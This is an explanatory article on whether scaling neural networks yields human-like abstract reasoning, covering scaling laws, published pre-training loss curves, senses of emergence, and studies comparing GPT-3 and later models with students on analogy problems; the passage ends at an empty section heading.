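# Whether scale makes neural networks reason like people, and the evidence for emergent abilities

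## What scale, abstraction and human-like reasoning mean

A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes, answers questions and solves problems. These models now complete analogies, judge grammar and solve visual puzzles that psychologists had long used to study abstract thought in people. In the early 2020s, the better-performing models were usually bigger, and many researchers attributed their performance to size. Others pointed to the variety of the training text, the extra training that companies add afterwards, or the way testers scored the tests. An older dispute is whether a network that gets the right answer has reasoned anything like a person does.

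### How a language model learns and answers

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and passes on a result. A learning procedure adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the outputs suit the inputs. A toy network with three input units, each linked to two output units, has six parameters. Modern networks can have millions, billions or trillions, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). A network's architecture is its fixed design, which includes the kinds of layer and how they connect. Most large language models use the transformer, in which information at one position in a text can direct attention to another position. Recurrent networks, which preceded it, were worse at learning links between distant words.

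Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. "Unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". During pre-training, the network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and zero for certainty. The average error over all tokens is the pre-training loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence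 that this prediction process produces.

A model can also pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "sea → mar, sun → sol, moon →", it may well continue with "luna". A test is zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples and the model has not been trained on the task.

After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, post-training uses instructions paired with good replies, people's preferences between answers, or problems whose solutions a program can check and reward. A model that has only been pre-trained might follow "What is the capital of France?" with another quiz question, because the web has many lists of questions. After post-training, it answers "Paris". According to Raschka, post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pre-training.

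Test-time computation is the computation a model does while answering. A model asked for 17 × 24 may get it wrong if it answers immediately, yet reach 408 if it first writes down 340 and 68 and adds them. Test-time computation also includes repeated attempts at a puzzle and brief further training on the puzzle itself.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used in training, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Computation rises roughly with the product of parameters and training tokens, so doubling both requires about four times as much computation.

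As networks grow, their pre-training loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace these "scaling laws" to teams led by Jared Kaplan in 2020 and Jordan Hoffmann in 2022. A common form for the effect of parameters alone is:

L(N) = L_inf + (N_c/N)^alpha

Here N is the number of parameters and L(N) is the loss of a network of that size. L_inf is the loss that would remain however large the network became, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "I really like". The constant N_c is the value of N at which the term (N_c/N)^alpha equals one, and the exponent alpha sets how steeply the loss falls as N grows. Researchers fit all three constants to the losses of networks they have already trained.

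If L_inf is 1.5, N_c is one billion and alpha is 0.1 (made-up values for illustration), a network with one billion parameters has a loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Doubling N multiplies the reducible part by (1/2)^0.1, or 0.933, which lowers the loss to 2.433. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token rises from 8.2% to 8.8%. Halving the reducible part, which brings the loss to 2.0, takes ten doublings, or a network 1,024 times as large.

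The formula assumes that text and computation do not run short. Even specialists struggled to balance network size against the amount of training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a lasting error in how developers set up their transformers, which they corrected only in 2022 by moving from "Kaplan scaling" to "Chinchilla-optimal" scaling. Kaplan scaling had favoured networks too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

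The law also describes loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. Berti and colleagues point out that performance on certain tasks does not follow the smooth trend at all. A small fall in loss might leave a puzzle score unchanged or change it greatly, and the formula does not predict which.

### Why two products seldom make a test of scale

A company's new model may well have more parameters, more and different text, a revised architecture and longer post-training all at once, since it was not built as an experiment. Companies combine these changes partly because, under the scaling law, extra parameters help little without extra data. They also do it for commercial reasons, since each change helps and customers want the best model.

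In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published pre-training losses for several years of their models, which let outsiders see for the first time how much post-training alone can change a score. The figures below come from a Chinese report on the release, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale.

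| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses cannot be compared because, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the number depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Within one company, models that predict text better do not always score higher. GPT-4.5 is a better predictor than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. Because o1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, the two models differ in both post-training and test-time computation, and the table does not show how much each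 contributed.

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that, except for GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The index is consistent with this. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the original index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Pre-training then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that the sample of text behind the curve is small.

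A lower loss can come from more computation or from better methods. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As 机器之心 reports, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the same page observed that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the very largest may have used more. Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement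 learning (training by reward) all use it. So a company may need a great deal of computation to discover methods that reduce the computation needed for a single training run.

The term "algorithmic" can cover changes to both data and architecture, so it doesn't identify which of them produced an ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for example, defines better software as reaching the same capability with less training computation, and its examples include filtering the training data. The two sides of Kaplan's comparison also interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations might save a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Similarly, the transformer's lead over older recurrent networks widens as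 both get bigger. Such a gain comes from the method and the scale jointly, and any split into percentages depends on the scale at which one measures it.

The fact that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, though scale may still be important. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same text by the same procedure, or to keep the size fixed and change the data.

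### Abstract reasoning, and three ways of resembling people

Abstract reasoning is the ability to find a rule or relation that holds regardless of the particular items involved, and to apply it to new items. For example, a planet is to the sun as an electron is to a nucleus because, in the schoolbook picture of the atom, the first orbits the second in both pairs. The pairs have almost nothing else in common, since a planet is enormously larger than an electron and the forces involved are different.

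*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) uses the same example to explain the processes that psychologists distinguish. Retrieval brings up candidates from memory. Given planet and sun, one might think of electron and nucleus, or of a satellite and the Earth. Mapping matches the roles, planet with electron and sun with nucleus, and can then extend the match, so that gravity corresponds to electromagnetism. Abstraction removes the particulars and leaves a "central force system" with empty slots for the centre, the orbiting body and the force. The processes overlap and need not run in that order. Surface similarity most easily misleads people during retrieval, even though they prefer relational matches once they see them. A test that supplies all the terms does not require retrieval, so passing it is evidence of mapping more than of retrieval.

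Calling a model's reasoning "human-like" can mean at least three things, which a letter puzzle can distinguish. If abc changes to abd, what should lmn change to? The usual answer is lmo, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Petersen and colleagues note that lmd is also valid, under the rule "replace the last letter with d".

Suppose that 80 of 100 people answer lmo, and that a model answers lmo in 80 of 100 trials. The model's accuracy is then human-like. But if nearly all of the other 20 people answered lmd, while the model's wrong answers were scattered strings such as lnn and mno, its errors would not be human-like, and one would suspect that it approached the problem differently. Even a perfect match in errors would not show that the model and people use the same mechanism. People might represent "advance the last letter by one" as a rule, while the network blends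 many similar puzzles from its training text and happens to make the same errors.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, and most headlines are about it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a full comparison should also include error patterns, signs of uncertainty such as reaction time, and what the solver can put into words, on tasks that are roughly as fair to people as to machines. They mention that people and language models both let knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of logic. For example, people are tempted to accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. To study mechanism, researchers have to look inside the system. In a neural network, they can alter an internal signal and watch whether the answer changes, an experiment that is seldom practical on a human brain.

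### Two senses of "emergent"

Language model researchers borrowed the word "emergent" from physics and biology, where it describes properties of a whole that one cannot work out from its parts separately. Under the most common definition for language models, from Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, an ability is emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. In this threshold sense of the word, performance stays near chance as scale grows, then climbs steeply past some point.

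Berti and colleagues describe a looser usage, widespread in the media, in which an ability is emergent if it develops during next-token prediction without explicit training for it. This is the untrained sense. An ability can easily be emergent in one sense but not the other. If a model family solves 20%, 40% and 60% of a set of riddles at three successive sizes, without having been trained on riddles, the ability is emergent only in the untrained sense. If a company trains all its models on long division and only the largest learns to do it, the ability may be emergent only in the threshold sense. The benchmark jumps that researchers reported in 2022 concern the threshold sense, whereas the claim about GPT-3's success at analogies concerns the untrained sense.

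In 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell proposed a stricter test for emergence, which requires a few variables inside the network to explain an ability without reference to individual weights. Temperature and pressure do this for a gas, predicting much of its behaviour without tracking any molecules. They want a strict test because a language model absorbs so much from its training text that an impressive answer may owe more to that text than to any reorganisation within the network. Berti and colleagues count 137 emergent abilities in the list by Wei's team, and most have never been tested this way.

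### Networks, rules and variables

The dispute over whether neural networks can reason with rules is decades older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property by construction because it stores "chase" separately from the slots for chaser and chased, but an ordinary neural network could learn one sentence and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not viable models of the mind.

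In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus made the point more precise using variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it gets the final digit wrong. A person who has grasped that the output is the same as the input would copy the number correctly. This network fails because it adjusts the weights into each output unit separately, and the last unit never had to produce a 1 during training.

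Some critics responded by building specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others showed that people are less systematic than the two had claimed. Newer architectures did not settle the matter. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still often fail to generalise systematically.

They nonetheless argue that the old case against networks is now much weaker, mainly because of the effects of large-scale training. Language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training text. Even with GPT-2, a small model by present standards, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. On this account, pre-training changes a network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions more readily than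 others. If two learners are told that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string and asked for another, one might offer "3,4 → 5" and the other "3,4 → 3". Both answers fit the example, so the difference comes from the learners' biases. A network trained on many varied tasks can come to favour rule-like answers that an untrained network of the same architecture would not.

The weakness here is how much text the models need. People learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large models routinely train on trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on a human-sized amount of text have a much less impressive command of language. The training text is also a product of grammar, logic and programming languages, so the models may have picked up symbolic structure from the data. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and make it part of their answer. They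 propose that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while the networks show how a system not made of symbols can solve those problems approximately.

Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can argue that if a large network handles "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" equally well, training may have built a symbolic system out of its units, in which case the success supports the symbolic view of thought. High scores are consistent both with a network that merely implements symbols and with one that does without them. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between the two, and they look to experiments on the internal workings of networks to find out where.

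## GPT-3 and students on four kinds of analogy problem

The best-known evidence that a language model can reason by analogy without training for it comes from *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023). The three psychologists, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave people and OpenAI's GPT-3 the same problems, which used grids of digits, strings of letters, pairs of words and short stories. "Emergent" in the title means that the model was not trained for the ability.

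GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was pre-trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text from the web. Webb and colleagues used text-davinci-003, then the newest version, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions and produce answers that people preferred. They set the model to choose the most probable token at every step, so it would normally give the same answer to the same problem.

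### Grids of digits

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a visual test that many psychologists regard as one of the best measures of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing. Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits and called the result the Digit Matrices. They wrote the problems for the experiment, so GPT-3 could not have met them in its training text. This grid follows the same rules as one of theirs, with different digits:

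```
[4 8 6]  [7 8 1]  [2 8 9]
[7 5 9]  [2 5 6]  [4 5 1]
[2 3 1]  [4 3 9]  [  ?  ]
```

The three positions in a cell can be solved separately. The middle digit stays the same along each row (8 in the first, 5 in the second, 3 in the third), so the missing cell has a 3 in the middle. The left digits in the first two rows are 4, 7 and 2, in different orders. The third row already has 2 and 4, so the missing left digit is 7. The right digits in each row are 6, 1 and 9, and the third row lacks a 6. The answer is 7 3 6. The problem tests abstract reasoning because other digits would work equally well.

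Some grids use a progression, such as the rows 3 5 7, 1 3 5, and 5 7 followed by a blank, where the answer is 9. Others use a logical rule, such as the middle cell of each row containing every digit found in the cells on either side.

Forty UCLA students each attempted one problem of each of 32 subtypes, after reading instructions and seeing one easy example. GPT-3 was given 40 problems of each subtype with no instructions or examples. Its prompt was just the grid, ending in an open bracket.

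GPT-3 did better on average than the students on every type of problem. When both had to produce the answer, the odds ratio in GPT-3's favour was 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91). The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a student who gets 60% right has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.88 gives odds of 2.82, or about 74% right. When both picked from eight options, the odds ratio was 6.27, which would raise the same 60% to about 90%. UCLA's own account of the research, Ober's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, gives scores of 80% for GPT-3 and just below 60% for the students, without separating the two ways of answering. The students' scores varied widely, and the best students solved every problem.

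### Strings of letters

The letter problems descend from a set that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell devised to study how people see one situation as another. The simplest are like the earlier puzzle in which abc changes to abd and lmn to lmo. Webb and colleagues made the problems harder by altering the second string so that the rule no longer applies to it literally. For example:

```
a b c d          →  a b c e
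i i j j k k l l  →  ?
```

The first two strings differ only in their last letter, which changes from d to the next letter of the alphabet, e. The third string, i i j j k k l l, is made of pairs, and each pair corresponds to a single letter in the first string. Its last unit is therefore "l l", and advancing that unit gives i i j j k k m m. Applying the rule literally would change only the final l and give i i j j k k l m. Psychologists call treating the pairs as units re-representation, because the solver has to redescribe the string before the analogy works.

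The six such alterations included writing the string backwards and putting an x between the letters, and a problem could combine up to three of them. Across all the problems, GPT-3 outscored 57 students with an odds ratio of 1.76 (1.34 to 2.31). The advantage came mainly from problems with no alteration, where the solver only has to repeat the change on new letters. Each further alteration multiplied GPT-3's odds of success by 0.51 and the students' by 0.66, so GPT-3's performance fell faster as the problems required more re-representation.

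GPT-3 also solved many problems that carried a rule from letters to words, such as turning "cold cool warm" into "cold cool hot". Its scores fell when Webb and colleagues removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" or put the problem into an ordinary sentence, but stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. Later tests used shuffled alphabets to examine whether GPT-3 had learned what a successor is or only the familiar order of the alphabet.

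### Pairs of words, and stories

The word problems had the form "vegetable is to cabbage as insect is to...", with a choice between "beetle" and "frog". Webb and colleagues used four existing collections with human scores. GPT-3 matched or beat people on two of them. On a third, from the SAT, the American college entrance test, it beat the estimated average for high-school students. It scored slightly below the human average on the fourth, where both GPT-3 and people did worse when the two halves of the analogy were far apart in meaning.

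The human scores for the main collection, the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test, came from 57 people in an earlier study. It isn't entirely clear who they were, because Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) describe them in one place in the preprint as UCLA undergraduates and in another as people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

People did clearly better than GPT-3 on the stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then reads two more stories and picks the better analogy. In the first, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell its attacker the computers it lacks, and is promised peace. In the second, the country sells the attacker a computer in exchange for the promise before any attack, and the attacker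 then uses it to guide the missiles. Both contain much the same events, but only the first has the same chain of causes as the hawk story.

This time the 54 students did better than GPT-3 (odds ratio 0.37, 0.21 to 0.63), and 15 of them made no mistakes. GPT-3 chose correctly more often than chance when the stories were about similar things, such as a hawk and an eagle. When they were about different things, such as a hawk and a country, it was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.065). Each condition had 36 comparisons, and the reported p-values correspond to 27 correct answers for similar stories and 24 for different ones. A difference of three answers is too small to show that GPT-3 could handle one kind and not the other. The 36 comparisons also came from only 18 source stories, each shown twice with the options in a different order.

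Webb and colleagues also tried GPT-3 informally on problems where an earlier story suggests the solution. In one, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its way. Without a story, GPT-3 proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After a story about a general who splits his army among several roads to avoid setting off mines, it proposed aiming several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, it proposed the injection again, unless the prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. People also tend to miss the connection until someone points it out. GPT-3 had probably read about the tumour experiment, since it could name the journal and year of publication, but it also succeeded with lesser-known stories. It failed badly when asked how to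 move gumballs between two bowls with a cane, a cardboard tube and other household objects, a task that children can do. It could match parts of the accompanying story to parts of the problem, but the devices it proposed would not have worked.

### Difficulty for the model and for people

Webb and colleagues also compared GPT-3's accuracy with the students' on each subtype of problem, because two solvers with the same average can succeed on different problems. The correlation was 0.39 across the 32 subtypes of digit matrix and 0.70 across 41 subtypes of letter string. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores rose and fell exactly with the students', and 0 would mean no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in GPT-3's accuracy that the students' accuracy predicts, which is about 15% for digit matrices and 49% for letter strings.

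These correlations are better evidence of human-likeness than the averages, but they are still limited. A grid with three rules is harder than a grid with one for almost any solver, including a conventional program that makes occasional errors, so some correlation would appear even between very different mechanisms. The correlations also reflect only which problems each side got wrong, not what the wrong answers were, so Lu's statement to Ober that GPT-3 "made similar mistakes" goes slightly beyond what they show.

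Progressions, a greater variety of rules and shuffled digits all made problems harder for both the students and GPT-3. Webb and colleagues take this as a sign of a human-like process, but the effects were much larger in GPT-3. In some logic problems, the digits keep their places from cell to cell, as in [9 7] [9 7 4 8] [4 8]. In others they are shuffled, as in [1 0] [5 0 7 1] [7 5], though the middle cell still contains every digit in the outer two. Shuffling multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. A solver who got 90% of the unshuffled problems right would fall to 82% with the students' ratio and to 35% with GPT-3's. Pooling 40 people of different ability tends to make such effects look smaller than they are in any one person, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. GPT-3 may have relied on digits staying in their places, whereas a person would compare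 the contents of the cells.

In a second experiment, GPT-3 and a new group of 47 students solved the matrices in order from easy to hard, with GPT-3's earlier answers left in its prompt. Both did almost as well on matrices with five rules as on those with one. Both also got worse at progressions, probably because they had just solved a run of matrices in which the same three digits recur in each row. Anyone still expecting that rule would put a 3 at the end of a matrix whose rows are 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 _, but the answer is 9.

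These results don't show how GPT-3 solves analogy problems. Webb and colleagues point out that a transformer compares every position in its input with every other and uses one set of internal signals to look up another, which could let it treat a role separately from whatever fills it. They couldn't check this because they had no access to GPT-3's internals. "We're just doing inputs and getting outputs," Webb told Ober. Later experiments on open models examine the internal signals directly.

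### How much came from size

It is tempting to credit GPT-3's results to its size, and Webb and colleagues do suggest that the sheer size and diversity of its training data may have forced it to develop human-like mechanisms. However, they did not test a smaller GPT-3. The supplement to the preprint compares four versions of the model, and all four derive from the same network of 175 billion parameters. They differ only in training:

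- davinci had only the original pre-training on web text.
- code-davinci-002 had further next-token training on computer code.
- text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002 and learned from example prompts with good replies.
- text-davinci-003 started from text-davinci-002 and learned from human ratings of its answers.

The last version of GPT-3 did best overall, but performance did not improve evenly across the kinds of problem. The version trained on extra code did well on digits and letters, which have a regular structure like that of code, but performed near chance on the word pairs. The original davinci did relatively well on the word pairs. The two later versions did well on both kinds, perhaps because of post-training, though Webb and colleagues say OpenAI may also have trained them on more ordinary text.

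So a network with 175 billion parameters could be good or nearly useless at word analogies depending on its later training, which means size alone was not enough. Size might still have been necessary, because a small network given the same code and human ratings might have learned much less from them. Testing this would require giving the smaller versions of GPT-3 the same later training, and the supplement contains no such test.

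Webb and colleagues also cite GPT-4 as evidence for scale. It was nearly perfect on stories about similar things and better than chance on stories about different things. They conclude that further scaling will probably make models more sensitive to causes. But they note that OpenAI had disclosed very little about GPT-4, so its success could equally reflect different data or post-training. A follow-up, *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), found that larger models scored close to the maximum on story analogies when prompted to generate their own hints. Such high scores made it hard to check whether the models and people struggled with the same stories, although four problems were much harder for the models.

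More recent comparisons do vary the number of parameters within a model family. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in several languages, Google's Gemma 3 models rise from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion on Arabic problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models gain 20.8 percentage points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 1.9 points between 8 and 32 billion. On Amharic problems, models of nearly every size stay close to chance, probably because they were trained on too little Amharic. More parameters seem to help with analogies only in languages sufficiently covered by the training text, and in some families the gains shrink as the models grow. These problems test culture and language, so parameter count might affect performance on digit matrices differently.

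### What the digits leave out

To solve one of Raven's original problems, a person has to divide an image into objects and notice that shape, colour and number vary separately before they can look for rules. In the digit version, brackets mark the cells, spaces separate the items, and each rule has its own position within the cell. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this format gives GPT-3, which could not process images, something close to symbols. In terms of the older dispute about networks and variables, the researchers had already picked out the variables, and GPT-3 had to work out how each one changed.

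They argue that the digit version keeps the core of the task. The students made about as many errors on the digits as 80 people in an earlier study had made on Raven's shapes, and both groups found the same types of problem hard. This suggests that finding the rules is the difficult part for people, who divide up a picture with little effort. For a neural network, however, dividing up the picture could well be the harder part. GPT-3's 80% is therefore evidence that it can find rules among objects that someone else has separated, which is a narrower ability than the one Raven's test measures.

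### Mixtral on the same problems

Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-3, and OpenAI decides how long it remains available, so it mattered whether the results would hold for a model anyone can download. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Mixtral-8x7B the digit matrices, the letter strings and a larger set of story analogies, enlarged to make the statistical test more sensitive. The effects on the digit matrices and the stories were again statistically significant and in the same direction. Mixtral did not outperform the students on the letter strings.

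GPT-3's win on the digit grids looks more reliable than its win on letter strings, where its advantage lay mostly in the easiest problems and shrank when the wording changed. Mixtral also beat students on the grids, with less than a third of GPT-3's parameters even at the full eight times seven billion its name suggests, so beating them evidently doesn't take 175 billion parameters. But Mixtral is a later model with different data, architecture and post-training, and we can't tell from the replication which of these made up for its smaller size.

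### Who writes the better word analogy

On most of the word problems, GPT-3 only had to choose between answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared the answers people and models give when they have to supply the last word themselves. They gave 846 problems to six recent models, 40 times each, and used 26,265 human answers from 2020 for comparison. Then 390 people rated the completed analogies from 1 to 7 for how similar the second relation was to the first.

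On average, raters slightly preferred the models' answers. The largest advantage was 0.18 of a point, for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The smaller of the two Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, had no significant advantage. Gemma 3, with 27 billion, did slightly better than that Qwen model, so the ratings do not simply rise with the number of parameters.

The models outscored people mainly by giving fewer weak answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's, and the rest of the human responses included many poor ones. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, the models' advantage disappeared, and two of the six scored significantly below people. Part of the difference in consistency came from the settings for the four open models, which excluded their least probable words.

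Liu and colleagues use an old theory that treats words as points in space to explain which answers people liked. According to the theory, the step from the first word to the second should be the same as the step from the third to the fourth, so that the four points form a parallelogram. Suppose we invent coordinates that put "kitten" at (2, 1), "cat" at (2, 4) and "chick" at (6, 1). The step from "kitten" to "cat" is three units up, and the same step from "chick" leads to (6, 4), where "chicken" should be. Real maps of this kind have hundreds of dimensions and come from counts of which words occur together in text.

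The models' advantage in the ratings was larger when their answers came closer than people's to completing the parallelogram, and when they used less common words. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to...", people most often wrote "youth", while models produced "immaturity", which raters scored higher. "Youth" is close to "child" in meaning, but it doesn't name something a child lacks or has yet to outgrow.

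The models' answers were good but not especially human-like. When Liu and colleagues split the human answers at random into two halves, the average similarity in meaning between the halves was 0.898. The closest model, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.825. The models also did not appear to find their answers by using parallelograms internally. In the four open models, the internal representations of the words predicted people's ratings much less well than the external map did.

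The ratings have a bias that may hide some of the models' better answers. Given "diary is to person as biography is to...", people tend to answer "author" and models tend to answer "subject". Both answers are defensible, since the person who writes a diary is also its subject. Raters preferred "author", and Liu and colleagues suspect that the raters had settled on the first relation that came to mind.

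## Altered analogy problems and the dispute over memorised answers

GPT-3's success at analogies would be much less impressive if its training text contained similar problems and their answers. Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote the digit matrices themselves, but letter-string puzzles date from the 1980s. The three psychologists told the journal's reviewers that a number of webpages discuss these puzzles. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training text to find out how many of those pages it contained.

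Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that a test is zero-shot only if the problems and their close variants are all new to the model. They asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, and it supplied some. This is circumstantial evidence at best that GPT-3 had seen such problems in training, because ChatGPT learned from more text than GPT-3. They also offered another explanation for why GPT-3 and the students struggled with the same problems. Problems that people find hard probably have fewer solutions in print, so a model that relied on printed solutions would do badly on them too.

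### How an altered problem tests for memory

Both sides have turned to counterfactual tasks, a term that Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. These are familiar tasks altered so that memorised material no longer helps. For example, someone who understands addition can work out that 5 + 6 makes 12 in base nine, where the left-hand digit counts nines, but someone who has only memorised sums will answer 11. Similarly, a solver that understands "the next letter" in general should do about as well in an unfamiliar alphabet as in the ordinary one, while one that depends on familiar strings should do worse.

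But a fall in the score could have other causes. The altered task may be harder, so experimenters also give it to people. The model may have failed to follow the new set-up, so they test it with easy questions, such as which letter follows g in the new alphabet.

Hodel and West put the alphabet in a random order and told GPT-3 to use it. The alphabet and problem below are new ones of the same kind:

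```
k x b y w l f z t n j r q a h v g m s d o e c u i p

f z t n  →  f z t r
q a h v  →  ?
```

In this alphabet n, j and r are consecutive, so the last letter of the first string has moved two places. Two places after v is m, so the answer is q a h m. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would count four places from n to r and answer q a h z. Replacing the last letter with r, which gives q a h r, is also valid, as lmd was in the earlier puzzle.

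### Letters in a new order

Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on 50 problems of each of six kinds, and 121 University of Washington students on 18 problems each. In the hardest condition, which combined the shuffled alphabet with steps of two letters, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds: adding a letter to the end of a string, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, and correcting a letter that broke the sequence. The students did about as well as on the ordinary problems. Webb had seen the altered problems beforehand and expected people to find them much harder too.

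GPT-3 still removed a repeated letter as well as before. Hodel and West report that sorting also held up, although a caption in their paper lists it among the problem types on which GPT-3 did significantly worse. Both tasks only require deleting or rearranging letters that are already there. But sorting depends on the shuffled order, so any success GPT-3 had with it could hardly have come from remembering the ordinary alphabet.

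The experiment used only one shuffled alphabet, and its check on understanding was lenient. Hodel and West tried two easier versions, one with the ordinary alphabet written out in the prompt and one with the shuffled alphabet but without the two-letter steps. GPT-3 passed if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, but it fell below that threshold when it had to move the first letter back in the shuffled alphabet.

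Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used 28 shuffled alphabets, in which 2 to 20 letters changed places, and invented alphabets of symbols such as * and %. They tested 263 people recruited online, along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, whereas the models did worse in the altered ones, and worst with symbols.

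The gap was smaller on problems with a further change, such as reversing the second string or doubling its letters. With one such change, people scored 35.8% and GPT-4 scored 27.1%. With three, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%, and the choice of alphabet no longer made much difference to either. People's accuracy also fell substantially when a problem combined symbols with one further change. The evidence that people reason robustly about letter strings therefore comes mostly from the easy problems.

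People and the models also made different kinds of errors. Lewis and Mitchell sorted 184 human errors and about 160 each from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Of the human errors, 38.6% followed a valid alternative rule, like q a h r above, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4 and 5.8% for GPT-3. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example, by adding two letters instead of one or going back to the ordinary alphabet. People had the largest share of answers unrelated to the problem (12.5%, against 2.7% for GPT-4), perhaps because some of them weren't trying very hard.

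### Moving the blank and rewriting the stories

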